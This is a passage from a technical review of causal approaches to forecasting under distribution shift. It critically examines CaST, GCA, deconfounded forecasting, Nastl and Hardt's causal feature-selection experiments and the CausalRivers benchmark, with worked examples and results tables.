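$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_e P(Y \mid X, E=e)\,P(E=e).$$

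The expression $do(X)$ means that somebody sets the input from outside. The formula takes the forecast for each environment and weights it by how common that environment is overall. An ordinary forecast weights it by how common the environment is among cases with the same input:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_e P(Y \mid X, E=e)\,P(E=e \mid X).$$

Suppose that when the input is high, the target is 10 in environment A and 20 in environment B. The two environments are equally common in the training data, but 90% of the high input values come from A. For a high input, a plain model predicts $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 11$. The adjusted forecast is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 15$. A third model recognises the environment and predicts 10 or 20 accordingly. Their mean squared errors depend on where high values come from after training:

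| Share of high values from B | Plain model | Adjusted model | Model that recognises the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in training | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| 30% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 50% | 41 | 25 | 0 |
| 90% | 73 | 25 | 0 |

Adjustment protects forecasts against a change in the mixture of environments. It makes them worse if the mixture stays the same, and in this example it improves them only once B supplies more than 30% of the high values. The adjusted forecast of 15 is correct for someone who plans to set the input to a high value regardless of the environment. A forecaster who only observes the input would do better to find out which environment currently applies.

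Recognizing the environment can improve forecasts even when the recognition is imperfect. Suppose that high values come equally often from A and B, and that a signal identifies the environment correctly 70% of the time. A model that relies entirely on the signal has an error of 30, which is worse than adjustment. A model that weights the two forecasts by their probabilities, 70% and 30%, has an error of 21. If the probabilities are correct, such a model never does worse on average than the adjusted one.

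### CaST: a learned set of environments

*Deciphering Spatio-Temporal Graph Forecasting* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CaST, the best-known model of this kind, for networks of sensors. Xia and colleagues assume a causal graph instead of estimating one. Its four variables are the sensors' past readings, their future readings, the *temporal environment* and the *spatial context*. Past readings influence future readings, and the environment and context each influence both. The environment stands for changing outside conditions, such as weather and events, and the context for a sensor's surroundings, including nearby sensors that may have no real influence on it. For simplicity, Xia and colleagues assume that the environment and context are independent.

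CaST handles the environment in four steps:

1. One part of the network summarises each sensor's recent history as an environment vector. Another part extracts local and periodic patterns, which the authors call the entity.
2. During training, the model replaces the environment vector with the nearest entry in a list of learned vectors, the *codebook*. Each entry represents one environment.
3. A penalty discourages the entity part from carrying information about which environment applies.
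4. A final network makes the forecast from both parts.

When forecasting new data, CaST averages the codebook entries, weighted by how likely each environment is. Xia and colleagues intend this to cover unfamiliar conditions. If one entry represents warm days with low air pressure and another cold days with high pressure, a mixture of the two can represent a day in between. Conditions outside the range of past ones are harder to represent. In the example with A and B, if a third environment required a forecast of 30, no weighted average of the two forecasts could reach it. Xia and colleagues list as a limitation that real environments may be unlimited in number and hard to sort into a finite set.

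The CaST paper describes its procedure as back-door adjustment, but CaST's weights depend on the current input, unlike those in the back-door formula. The formula therefore does not explain CaST's accuracy. CaST is closer to a model that recognises the environment, which is a better aim for a forecaster.

CaST computes the environment from the same history that an ordinary network would receive, so the environment adds no information. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network could learn the same forecast without a codebook. If the codebook helps, it must be because it makes the pattern easier to learn from limited data.

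### Filtering the links between sensors

Xia and colleagues considered that back-door adjustment for the spatial context would take too much computation, because every sensor has its own surroundings. CaST instead refers to *front-door adjustment*, which uses an intermediate step between input and target. *AirRadar* (2025), which estimates air quality across China, later applied back-door adjustment to spatial context.

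Suppose that traffic at one junction affects a second junction only through the vehicles on the road between them, and that unmeasured events raise traffic at both junctions. If the events do not affect the connecting road directly, a researcher can estimate how the first junction affects the road, and then how the road affects the second junction while holding the first one fixed. With $M$ for traffic on the connecting road, the formula is

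$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_m P(M=m \mid X) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid M=m, X=x')\,P(X=x').$$

CaST uses an unmeasured intermediate variable, a filtered version of the sensors' features that the network learns during training. CaST passes this variable straight to the final network and leaves out the formula's average over other possible inputs $x'$.

The filter starts from three properties of each pair of connected sensors: their distance, the correlation of their readings, and how similar the readings are when one series lags behind the other. It then shares information between neighboring links, so that an accident on one road can weaken one link and strengthen another. It outputs a strength for each link, which Xia and colleagues call causal. But distance and similarity do not measure influence. Two nearby sensors under the same weather can have highly correlated readings without affecting each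 other.

As a check, the paper examines four air quality stations in Beijing during one week of November 2019. When a south wind blew, the links from one station to two stations south of it became stronger, which the paper attributes to the wind carrying pollution southward. However, a south wind usually means one that blows from the south, which would carry pollution north. Either the paper uses the term for a wind blowing the other way, or the links that strengthened ran against the wind.

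### Where CaST's accuracy comes from

Xia and colleagues tested CaST on traffic in San Bernardino, California, and on fine-particle pollution in Beijing and Guangzhou. Each forecast uses the previous 24 steps to predict the next 24, which span two hours for traffic and one day for pollution. They trained every neural network five times and compared CaST with nine other methods. The table shows average mean absolute errors and the number of adjustable weights in the two leading models.

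| Data | CaST | Best other model | CaST's lead | Weights, CaST | Weights, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Bernardino traffic | 16.44 | 17.06 (AGCRN) | 3.6% | 391,000 | 189,000 |
| Beijing pollution | 22.90 | 23.43 (AGCRN) | 2.3% | 350,000 | 189,000 |
| Guangzhou pollution | 12.36 | 12.43 (MTGNN) | 0.6% | 212,000 | 156,000 |

CaST had the lowest average error on all three datasets, but its lead in Guangzhou was smaller than the variation between MTGNN's training runs. Three other models had a lower root mean squared error than CaST in traffic forecasts 85 minutes to two hours ahead.

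CaST is also up to twice as large as its closest competitors. Size alone does not explain its lead, because STGNCDE, with 372,000 weights, did worse on every dataset. But STGNCDE has a completely different design, so the comparison does not show how much CaST's size helped. A better control would keep CaST's design and replace the codebook with ordinary features of the same size, though Xia and colleagues do not report one.

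When Xia and colleagues removed CaST's environment features, the error rose only slightly. Removing the entity features increased it much more. They take this as a sign that the model separates the two successfully, but it also means that the part intended to handle changing conditions contributes little.

Another experiment, on the Beijing data, shows more clearly that CaST's lead there depended on how it combines information from different stations. The experiment kept the environments but replaced the filter for spatial links with two common alternatives. The error rose from 22.90 to 23.77 with one and 24.28 with the other, both higher than the 23.43 of AGCRN, which has no codebook.

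The traffic data are a poor test of robustness. They cover July and August 2016, and the test set is the final tenth, about six days. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) criticises common traffic datasets for covering such short periods that they miss changes like new roads. The Beijing data contain a larger shift, since training ended in August and testing covered November and December. Yet removing parts of the model made less difference there than on the traffic data.

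To interpret the environments, Xia and colleagues looked at one Beijing station. One of the ten environments was much more common in the test period, and it had low temperatures and high air pressure on average, although CaST had received no weather data. This is weak evidence that CaST discovered the weather, because almost any group of hours concentrated in November and December would have a low average temperature. The environment could equally represent heating, winter traffic or a typical winter pattern in the pollution readings.

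### A shared graph with different strengths

CaST applies one model to changing conditions in one place. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Time-Series Forecasting under Causal Conditional Shift*, transfer a model between places, for example from Beijing to Tianjin. They assume that the same variables influence each other in both places, but allow the strength of that influence to differ. In their example, blood glucose and insulin are linked in everyone, but the response is slower in older people.

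This assumption is weaker than invariance, which would also require the strengths to stay the same. The shared graph doesn't specify the strengths in the new place, so a model can't rely on data from the old place alone. The method, GCA, uses all the training data from the old place and 5% of the training data from the new one.

GCA estimates a Granger graph for each place, lag by lag, and forecasts from the inputs that the graph keeps. In simplified form, training minimises

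$$L_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{new}} + \gamma \lVert A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} \rVert_1 + \lambda\left(R(A_{\text{old}}) + R(A_{\text{new}})\right).$$

$L$ measures how badly the model fits the data from each place, and $A$ is the estimated graph. The third term penalises differences between the two graphs, and the last, $R$, penalises the number and strength of links. The third term changes only the new graph, because errors caused by the small amount of new data could otherwise spoil the graph from the old place. Two further sets of learned numbers let the delays and strengths differ between places.

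Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error in the new place, which rises with the difference between the graphs. In the proof, they assume that this difference limits how far the two models' forecasts can diverge. Under that assumption, the two models must make identical forecasts if their graphs are identical, which contradicts the method's starting point that places with the same graph can have different strengths.

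GCA was tested on air quality in Beijing, Tianjin, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, using all 12 ordered pairs of cities and five training runs for each. Its mean absolute error averaged 0.275 in normalised units, compared with 0.318 for a recurrent network trained on the same data from both cities and 0.309 for SASA, which aligns non-causal associations between series. Autoformer, a network designed for periodic series and adapted here for transfer, came closest at 0.290 and beat GCA for three of the 12 pairs.

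GCA's advantage over SASA could come from its use of causal direction, but the two models also differ in other ways. Variants of GCA provide more direct evidence. Removing the penalty that aligns the graphs made its forecasts only slightly worse. Another variant, trained only on the target pollutant, produced a less reliable graph, but its average error was 0.270, slightly lower than the full model's. In simulations, forecasts improved as the estimated graph became more accurate, but both would normally improve during training even if neither caused the other.

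GCA's lead was larger for human motion, where its squared error was 35% below that of the next-best method. The assumption is also more convincing there, because everyone's joints connect in the same way, whereas cities differ in industry, terrain and climate. If an unmeasured condition such as wind creates the same false Granger link in two cities, aligning their graphs will preserve it.

### Estimating a hidden confounder from past data

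A model can estimate a hidden confounder as a continuously changing quantity instead of sorting conditions into a list of environments. *Deconfounded Time Series Forecasting* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of El Niño, which affects air pressure, humidity and temperature. A model that doesn't account for El Niño may learn that pressure predicts temperature and then fail when the climate pattern changes.

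The method divides the inputs into "treatments" $A_t$ and other variables $X_t$. A recurrent network uses past values of both to estimate the hidden confounder $\hat Z_t$. A second network uses $X_t$ and $\hat Z_t$ to predict each treatment separately. If $X_t$ does not explain why several treatments move together, $\hat Z_t$ has to. Any forecasting model can then use $\hat Z_t$ as an additional input.

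A confounder that affects only one treatment would not make several treatments move together, so the second network helps little in finding it. Gao and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the information needed about the true confounders as the data grow. This holds only if those confounders follow the dynamics that the method assumes, which is uncertain in real data.

In a simulation that meets the assumptions, the estimates had a correlation above 0.85 with the true confounder. When the confounding changed, the error rose by less than 15%, compared with 40% to 60% for ordinary models. The task is fairly easy in this simulation because the confounder strongly influences every treatment and there is little noise.

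The researchers then used daily climate data from South Australia, training on 1980 to 2010 and testing on 2016 to 2020. The table gives mean squared errors for the shortest and longest forecasts, with and without the estimated confounders.

| Model | 12 days, without | 12 days, with | 48 days, without | 48 days, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.368 | 0.210 |
| TimeMixer | 0.391 | 0.220 | 0.538 | 0.222 |
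| TimesNet | 0.330 | 0.208 | 0.391 | 0.208 |
| PatchTST | 0.350 | 0.218 | 0.414 | 0.215 |
| Nonstationary Transformer | 0.238 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.210 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that the improvement grows with the length of the forecast, but this happens only because most of the ordinary models get worse. With the estimated confounders, all five models have almost the same error, and it is no higher at 48 days than at 12. Forecasts of daily weather normally lose accuracy over such a period, whereas a forecast of the usual value for the time of year is equally accurate at any range. The estimated confounders may therefore mainly encode the season. Adding the date as an input would test this, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a test. Information from the forecast period could also have reached the estimated confounders by mistake, which would also keep the error from growing with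 the length of the forecast.

The size of the gain also depends on the model used for comparison. The Nonstationary Transformer, which already corrects for changes in the level and spread of a series, improved by only 1% to 12% with estimated confounders. The best model with estimated confounders had an error 3% to 13% lower than the Nonstationary Transformer without them, depending on forecast length. The study added eight confounder features but did not include a control with eight additional features of another kind.

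Gao and colleagues report that the features have a correlation of 0.73 with the Southern Oscillation Index, a pressure measure that tracks El Niño, and conclude that the features represent genuine atmospheric drivers. The correlation suggests that the features contain some relevant information, but nearly half of the index's variation remains unexplained. Since the index is public, a forecaster could also add it directly, but the study does not compare the two approaches.

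### Can data identify the hidden condition?

A learned environment can improve forecasts without being the real confounder. As in the two-river example, a hidden driver and a direct influence can produce identical records, so researchers cannot tell from a good fit alone which is present. They need additional assumptions or more varied data.

Hidden confounders are easier to handle when they stay constant. *Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Causal Models* (Li, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) shows that researchers can recover causal effects despite hidden characteristics of each location, provided these do not change and there are enough data for each location. A road's number of lanes, for example, affects its traffic in every hour, so comparing different hours on the same road removes much of the confounding. The result does not cover confounders that change over time, such as weather and accidents.

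Environments that differ in known ways can also help. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) considers a linear relation in which hidden causes affect both the inputs and the target. The relation is identifiable if the average inputs vary across environments in enough independent directions, which takes at least $p$ environments for $p$ inputs. A linear model with the past 24 readings from each of Beijing's 34 stations has 816 inputs, so it would need at least 816 suitably different environments. CaST's codebook for Beijing has ten environments, which the model has to infer.

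When confounders change over time and have no labels, researchers usually have to assume that they can be inferred from past data. *Balanced Twins* (2026) states this assumption. It estimates the effect of an intervention on electricity use when hidden traits, such as ecological awareness, influence who takes part. The method works if these traits can be inferred from earlier electricity use, but the records alone can't show whether an important trait is missing from them.

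A practical test would be to withhold a measured condition, such as weather, from CaST and compare its forecasts with those of the same model given weather data. If the learned environments were a good substitute for weather, adding the measurements would improve the forecasts only slightly. Xia and colleagues compared the environments with weather only after training, so their study does not show whether one can substitute for the other.

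Some researchers avoid part of the problem by using divisions that exist outside the model. *Every Client Is an Environment* (2026) treats each data owner as one environment, and *RiskTraf* defines environments by measured congestion. *RiskTraf* also cites evidence that such methods bring limited gains when the divisions do not match the correlations that change.

### Adapting to current conditions

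Results from recent traffic studies are mixed on whether searching for stable relations helps. *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) added invariant risk minimisation and CauSTG, another method for handling distribution shift, to existing traffic models. Neither improved them consistently.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with STOP, the model introduced in *Robust Spatio-Temporal Centralized Interaction for OOD Learning*. It limits direct exchange of information between sensors, disturbs the remaining exchange during training, and trains on the environments that are hardest for it. Tested on six datasets against 14 competing models, STOP improved forecasts under changed conditions by up to 17%.

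*VaryST* (2026) then compared STOP with the VaryST model, which adapts to current conditions. Both were trained on Californian traffic data from 2011 and forecast each year from 2012 to 2017 without further training. VaryST's mean absolute error was 16% to 22% lower than STOP's in every year. This agrees with the example of environments A and B, in which recognising the current environment worked better than guarding against all of them. However, VaryST also uses a long stretch of recent observations, so some of its advantage may come from having more information.

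The hidden environment is hardest to recognize when conditions are changing. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) examined forecasts of traffic speed one hour ahead in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Foundation models were much more accurate overall than a simple baseline that looks up which speeds followed the current speed at the same sensor in the past, but during transitions between traffic regimes, all methods failed to a similar degree. If a road is still clear but will be congested within the hour, a model can identify the current environment correctly and still make a bad forecast.

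## Sixteen transfer tasks: causal features against all features

The strongest evidence against keeping only causal features comes from classification, not forecasting. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt studied 16 yes-or-no questions from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as whether a person has diabetes or voted in a presidential election. The data are tables in which most rows each describe one person.

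The study still matters for forecasting because it tests causal selection under deliberate shifts. The cyclone studies had no such test, and the Ontario study had only a mild one. In every task, the researchers train models on one group and test them on another. The table gives five examples, with the number of inputs in each of the three sets they compared.

| Task | Training group | Test group | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
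|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | Rest of the country | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Other or no insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

### Sorting the inputs

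Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called an input *causal* if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The *arguably causal* set adds inputs that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them. *Anti-causal* inputs are effects of the target.

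In the diabetes task, the four causal inputs are sex, education, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another 13 are arguably causal, including body mass index, exercise, diet and income. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Six inputs are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, stroke and heart disease. The last two, state and survey year, belong to none of these groups.

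The causal set is incomplete. It omits body weight because weight and the outcome influence each other, and the data contain neither age nor family history. In the income task, the causal set consists of age, sex, race and place of birth, while education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal. The worst-case guarantee for causal models holds only if the inputs include all direct causes, so the arguably causal set is the fairer test of the theory, although it can't include causes missing from the data.

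### All inputs did best in every task

For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. They tuned the models only on data from the training group, so no model could adapt to the test group. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

Models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both groups in all 16 tasks, although some of the leads were within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those with only the causal inputs in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than give the most common answer every time.

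The spread in accuracy varied a lot between tasks. For income, accuracies in New England ranged from about 60% to about 80%, including the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer. For diabetes, they all lay between about 82.5% and 83.5%. Most people in the survey don't have diabetes, so it is hard to be more accurate than a model that always answers "no", and the diabetes task is little help in judging which inputs are best.

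A causal model could be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy in a new group, so Nastl and Hardt also measured the drop in accuracy from the training group to the test group. The drop was significantly smaller with all inputs than with the causal inputs in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal inputs only when predicting deaths in hospital, because the models always predicted the most common answer. The drops with all inputs and with the arguably causal inputs were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

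Part of each drop comes from a change in how common the outcome is, rather than from unstable relations. In the diabetes task, a model that always gives the same answer loses 4.7 percentage points of accuracy because diabetes is more common in the test group. The trained models lost nearly the same amount, about 4 to 5 points. In the income task, a constant answer loses 7.7 points, while the trained models lost between about 2 and 8, so the choice of inputs made a difference there.

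The evidence against the short causal lists is very strong, and the evidence against the longer ones is weaker. Removing the inputs that were not even arguably causal reduced accuracy somewhat and did not make the models more stable, though it rarely made them less stable.

### Effects of the target, causal discovery and invariant learning

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. On their own, these inputs predicted no better than a constant answer in the training group, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test group. Adding them to the causal inputs still improved test-group accuracy in all five tasks. An input that is unreliable alone can still help when combined with others, as the gas price did in the earlier electricity example.

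Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant risk minimisation, VREx and three other methods designed to find stable relations. These methods need several training groups, which eight of the tasks had. None of the five beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs.

The causal discovery algorithm PC found causes in only four of 14 tasks, and FCI, a related algorithm that allows for hidden variables, found them in only one. Both identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect. Their implementation also required dividing continuous inputs into five categories, which loses information.

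Invariant causal prediction ran on six tasks and rejected every subset of inputs in four of them. In the voting task it found no causes. For unemployment it returned two inputs, one of which was whether the person had worked in the previous week, a consequence of being unemployed. The rejections could mean that the targets' mechanisms differ between groups or that important causes are missing. They could also result from the large samples, since a test on more than 100,000 rows can detect differences too small to affect a prediction.

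Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of inputs in each of 14 tasks to check whether some other selection would have worked. A subset significantly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly in an online learning tool. None of the winning subsets included the input that records which skill the question tests. The skill clearly influences the answer, so removing a causal input made the model more robust here. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training and test schools, and the models may have learned too little about the skills that were common in the test schools.

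### The reply: unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 that the conditions of the theory did not hold in these data. Nastl and Hardt had published estimates of concept shift for individual inputs, which measure how much an input's relation to the target differs between the two groups. Machlanski and colleagues examined these estimates for income, public health insurance and voting, the tasks where the causal inputs performed worst relative to the full set.

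Several inputs labelled causal had changed the most. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition in the insurance task. Many inputs that were not causal had changed little or not at all. Only the models that used all inputs could rely on these stable relations.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. But a feature can also be correctly labelled and still have an effect that varies from place to place, and causal selection does not protect against this. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. Race may likewise affect income everywhere, but more in some regions.

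Estimates for single inputs can also be misleading. Suppose that people born in one country mostly work in hospitals in New England but on farms elsewhere. Birthplace then relates to income differently in the two regions, even if it has the same effect among people in the same job. A model that includes occupation could remain accurate.

The reply also criticises Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before they chose the causal inputs. This is a fair objection to a test of the theory, but it is less helpful to somebody building a model, because measuring concept shift in a new group requires knowing the outcomes there. Nastl and Hardt had already written that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, so the two sides disagree mainly about what follows from this.

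### How strong must the shift be?

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which causal selection wins. They generated the target as

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal input, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the non-causal inputs, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. In the training data $s = 1$. When $s$ was still 1 in the test data, linear regression on all inputs was more accurate than regression on $x$ alone. When they set $s$ to −1, which reverses every non-causal relation, regression on $x$ alone was more accurate.

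A short calculation gives the point at which the ranking changes. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, and $B$ is the sum of the squared weights in $\mathbf{b}$, then with unlimited training data the expected squared errors are

$$1 + (1-s)^2 B \ \text{ with all inputs}, \qquad 1 + s^2 B \ \text{ with } x \text{ alone}.$$

They are equal at $s = 0.5$. Leaving out the non-causal inputs therefore helps only if their relations to the target lose more than half of their strength, and a full reversal is far beyond that point.

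The simulation is better evidence for choosing stable inputs than for choosing causal ones. Nothing in the equation makes $\mathbf{r}$ non-causal, since it enters in the same way as $x$. If the labels were swapped, $\mathbf{r}$ would contain causes whose effects reverse, $x$ would be a non-causal input that stays reliable, and causal selection would lose.

Nastl and Hardt ran a more detailed simulation with a cause of the target, an effect of it, a spurious input and several confounders. They trained on 1,000 cases and tested on 1,000 others after shifting one part of the system by between 0 and 10 units, where the random noise had a standard deviation of 1. Using all inputs gave the best accuracy, except that the causal model did better when only the effect of the target shifted and the shift was strong.

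An earlier example gives an idea of what "strong" can mean. In it, an input $Z$ echoes a hidden driver $H$. The model gives $Z$ a weight of one half and has a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 without $Z$. If something now raises $Z$ by $\delta$ without affecting the target, the error becomes

$$0.5 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

This exceeds 1 only if $\delta$ is larger than about 1.4, which is one standard deviation of $Z$. A shift of that size is large for the average of a group but fairly common for a single day in a time series.

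### Why inputs that are not causes can help

Nastl and Hardt removed the non-causal inputs one at a time to see which ones mattered. In the income task, removing marital status, employer health insurance, or the survey year noticeably reduced accuracy in New England. Employer insurance indicates what kind of job a person has, even though it doesn't raise their pay. In the voting task, opinions on issues such as abortion and gun control helped, perhaps because they identify social groups that vote at similar rates across the country.

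Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation, attribute the results to hidden confounders that are distributed differently in different groups. They measure concept shift as

$$I(Y; E \mid X),$$

the information that the group $E$ still provides about the target $Y$ once the inputs $X$ are known. It is zero if the relation is invariant. A hidden confounder that varies between groups raises it, and inputs that carry information about the confounder lower it again.

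The example with $Z$ shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose that the hidden driver $H$ itself rises by $\delta$ in the new group, and $Z$ rises with it. The expected squared errors are then

$$1 + \delta^2 \ \text{ without } Z, \qquad 0.5 + \frac{\delta^2}{4} \ \text{ with } Z.$$

For $\delta = 2$, the error is 5 without $Z$ and 1.5 with it. The causal model is worse for every value of $\delta$, and the gap grows with the shift. Whether including $Z$ helps or hurts therefore depends on which part of the system shifts, and a model builder rarely knows this in advance.

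Abbavaram and colleagues also report accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's three sets of inputs, but they don't specify which tasks the figures cover. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in new groups. Group DRO trains a model to reduce the error in the group where it is largest.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
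| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The best result again came from using all inputs, but three of the five methods did slightly better with only the arguably causal ones. Most of the improvement came from adding plausible causes to the short causal list. Adding the remaining inputs changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

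A variable caused by the target can also have a stable relation to it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives the example of diagnosing skin cancer in populations with different skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its relation to the disease changes between populations. Another symptom may look the same in both, and a model that leaves it out loses useful information without becoming more robust.

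If there are no hidden confounders and the target's own mechanism stays the same, the best stable set leaves out only the target's effects whose own mechanisms change and everything those effects influence. This set can be much larger than the set of causes. Choosing inputs this way requires knowing both the causal graph and which mechanisms will change.

### What carries over to time series

The improvement that Nastl and Hardt found from adding effects of the target doesn't carry over directly to forecasting, because a forecaster can't observe those effects in time. But effects of the target's past values are available, and they can help when the target is badly measured or reported late. Searches for flu symptoms helped in this way.

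For a forecast one step ahead, the rule for the best stable set excludes no inputs, because none of them is an effect of the target. As in the earlier argument from unlimited data, only limited data or hidden confounders can then justify dropping inputs that are not causes.

Limited data are a bigger problem in forecasting than in these tasks. The smallest of the 16 datasets, on voting, has 8,280 rows, and the largest has 5.9 million. With so many rows, most models can learn to ignore useless inputs, so shortening the list helps little. When data are limited, as in the stock study, a shorter list can help whether or not its inputs are causes. The 16 tasks are therefore poor evidence against short lists in general. They do provide good evidence that choosing inputs because they are causal adds little when overfitting is not the main problem.

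Causal selection should also reduce accuracy less in forecasting than it did in the 16 tasks, where many of the causal sets had little predictive power. A time series usually has a strong direct cause in its own recent past, which any causal selection would keep.

Stable proxies are as useful in forecasting as they were in the income and voting tasks. The calendar is the most obvious example. The hour of the day stands in for daylight, working hours and habits that nobody has measured, though it doesn't itself cause anyone to switch on a light. Such an input helps as long as those habits last and can hurt when they change, as in the example with $Z$.

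A forecaster may also obtain a few observations after conditions have changed. Kostin and colleagues worked out when these are enough to choose between several sets of inputs. Their procedure trains a linear model for each set on the old data and then compares the models on the new data. If none of them comes close to a model trained on the new data alone, it uses that model instead. Suppose that there are $M$ candidate models and that each of the others has an expected squared error at least $\Delta$ above that of the best. The number of new observations needed to benefit is then of the order

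$$n \approx \frac{\log M}{\Delta},$$

provided that the old data are plentiful and the inputs have not moved too far. The researchers also prove that with two candidates, no method can reliably choose the better one with far fewer observations.

Large shifts tend to make $\Delta$ large, so causal knowledge is most useful after them. Partial knowledge also helps because it shortens the list of candidates. After a small shift, the models are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one adds little error. The proof assumes independent observations, so a forecaster would need more observations if the data were autocorrelated.

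Nastl and Hardt conclude that proponents of causal methods now have to provide real datasets on which those methods succeed. They suggest two places to look, one of which is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia to decide which patients could safely stay at home. In the records, patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this relation would have recommended home treatment for patients whose survival depended on hospital care.

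In the other example, researchers trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy dropped sharply when the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, but it held up if the researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. A simpler explanation is that the grouping gave each measurement the same name before and after the change, which would help a non-causal model just as much.

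Forecasting needs successful real cases too. A suitable dataset would contain a known break in conditions, and researchers would have to choose the causal inputs using only data from before the break. Their model would need to beat both a model that uses all the inputs and one that uses the same number of inputs chosen without causal reasoning.

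## German rivers: checking recovered graphs against known ones

The studies of storms, electricity demand and stock returns could not check whether the selected inputs were causes, because nobody knows the true causal graph of a hurricane or a stock market. Real time series with a known graph are rare. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) lists almost 30 datasets for testing causal methods, but few are time series. The real time series it lists have at most 14 variables, except for one on an industrial system, which has 233.

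River water that passes one measuring station reaches the next one downstream some time later, so a map of the river network also serves as a causal graph. Stein and colleagues collected river flow readings, in cubic metres per second, from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The readings cover 2019 to 2023 at 15-minute intervals. A separate set covers 42 of the eastern stations from 9 September to 10 October 2024, when extreme rain caused a flood on the Elbe.

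The graphs combine information from eight government agencies with satellite data, German Wikipedia pages on individual rivers and manual work, and every link was checked by hand. The eastern graph has 651 links, and 596 of its stations have exactly one station directly downstream.

The map is a good reference, but it doesn't capture everything that influences the flow, such as dams, canals, pumped storage and tides. Pan and colleagues add that unmeasured rain and missing tributaries can confound the relation between two stations even when the direction of flow is certain. *fastC-GC*, a later paper on Granger methods (*fastC-GC and fastC-GC*, 2026), therefore treats the network as geographic context rather than a complete causal ground truth.

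### Ordering rivers by size

Stein and colleagues tested the methods on small groups of stations, because most methods cannot handle hundreds of series at once. They also tried simple rules that do not involve causal discovery. One finds the lag at which two stations' readings correlate most strongly and draws the arrow from the station whose readings change first. Another draws the arrow from the station with the smaller average flow to the one with the larger, since rivers usually grow as they run downstream. A stricter version links each station only to the one with the next larger average flow.

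The score is again the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The rule based on average flow cannot reach 1, because it draws an arrow between every pair of stations. Five connected stations normally have 4 real links out of 20 possible links. A perfect ordering by size includes all 4, but also 6 of the 16 absent links, which gives a score of 0.81.

The table gives the average scores for groups of five stations in eastern Germany. In the chains, each station has at most one station upstream. In the groups with a hidden split, the researchers removed the station above a point where a river divides.

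| Method | All connected groups | Short distances | Chains | One unrelated station | Hidden split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Next larger river | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Lag of highest correlation | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Linear Granger (VAR) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
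| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CDMI (neural Granger) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Causal Pretraining | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

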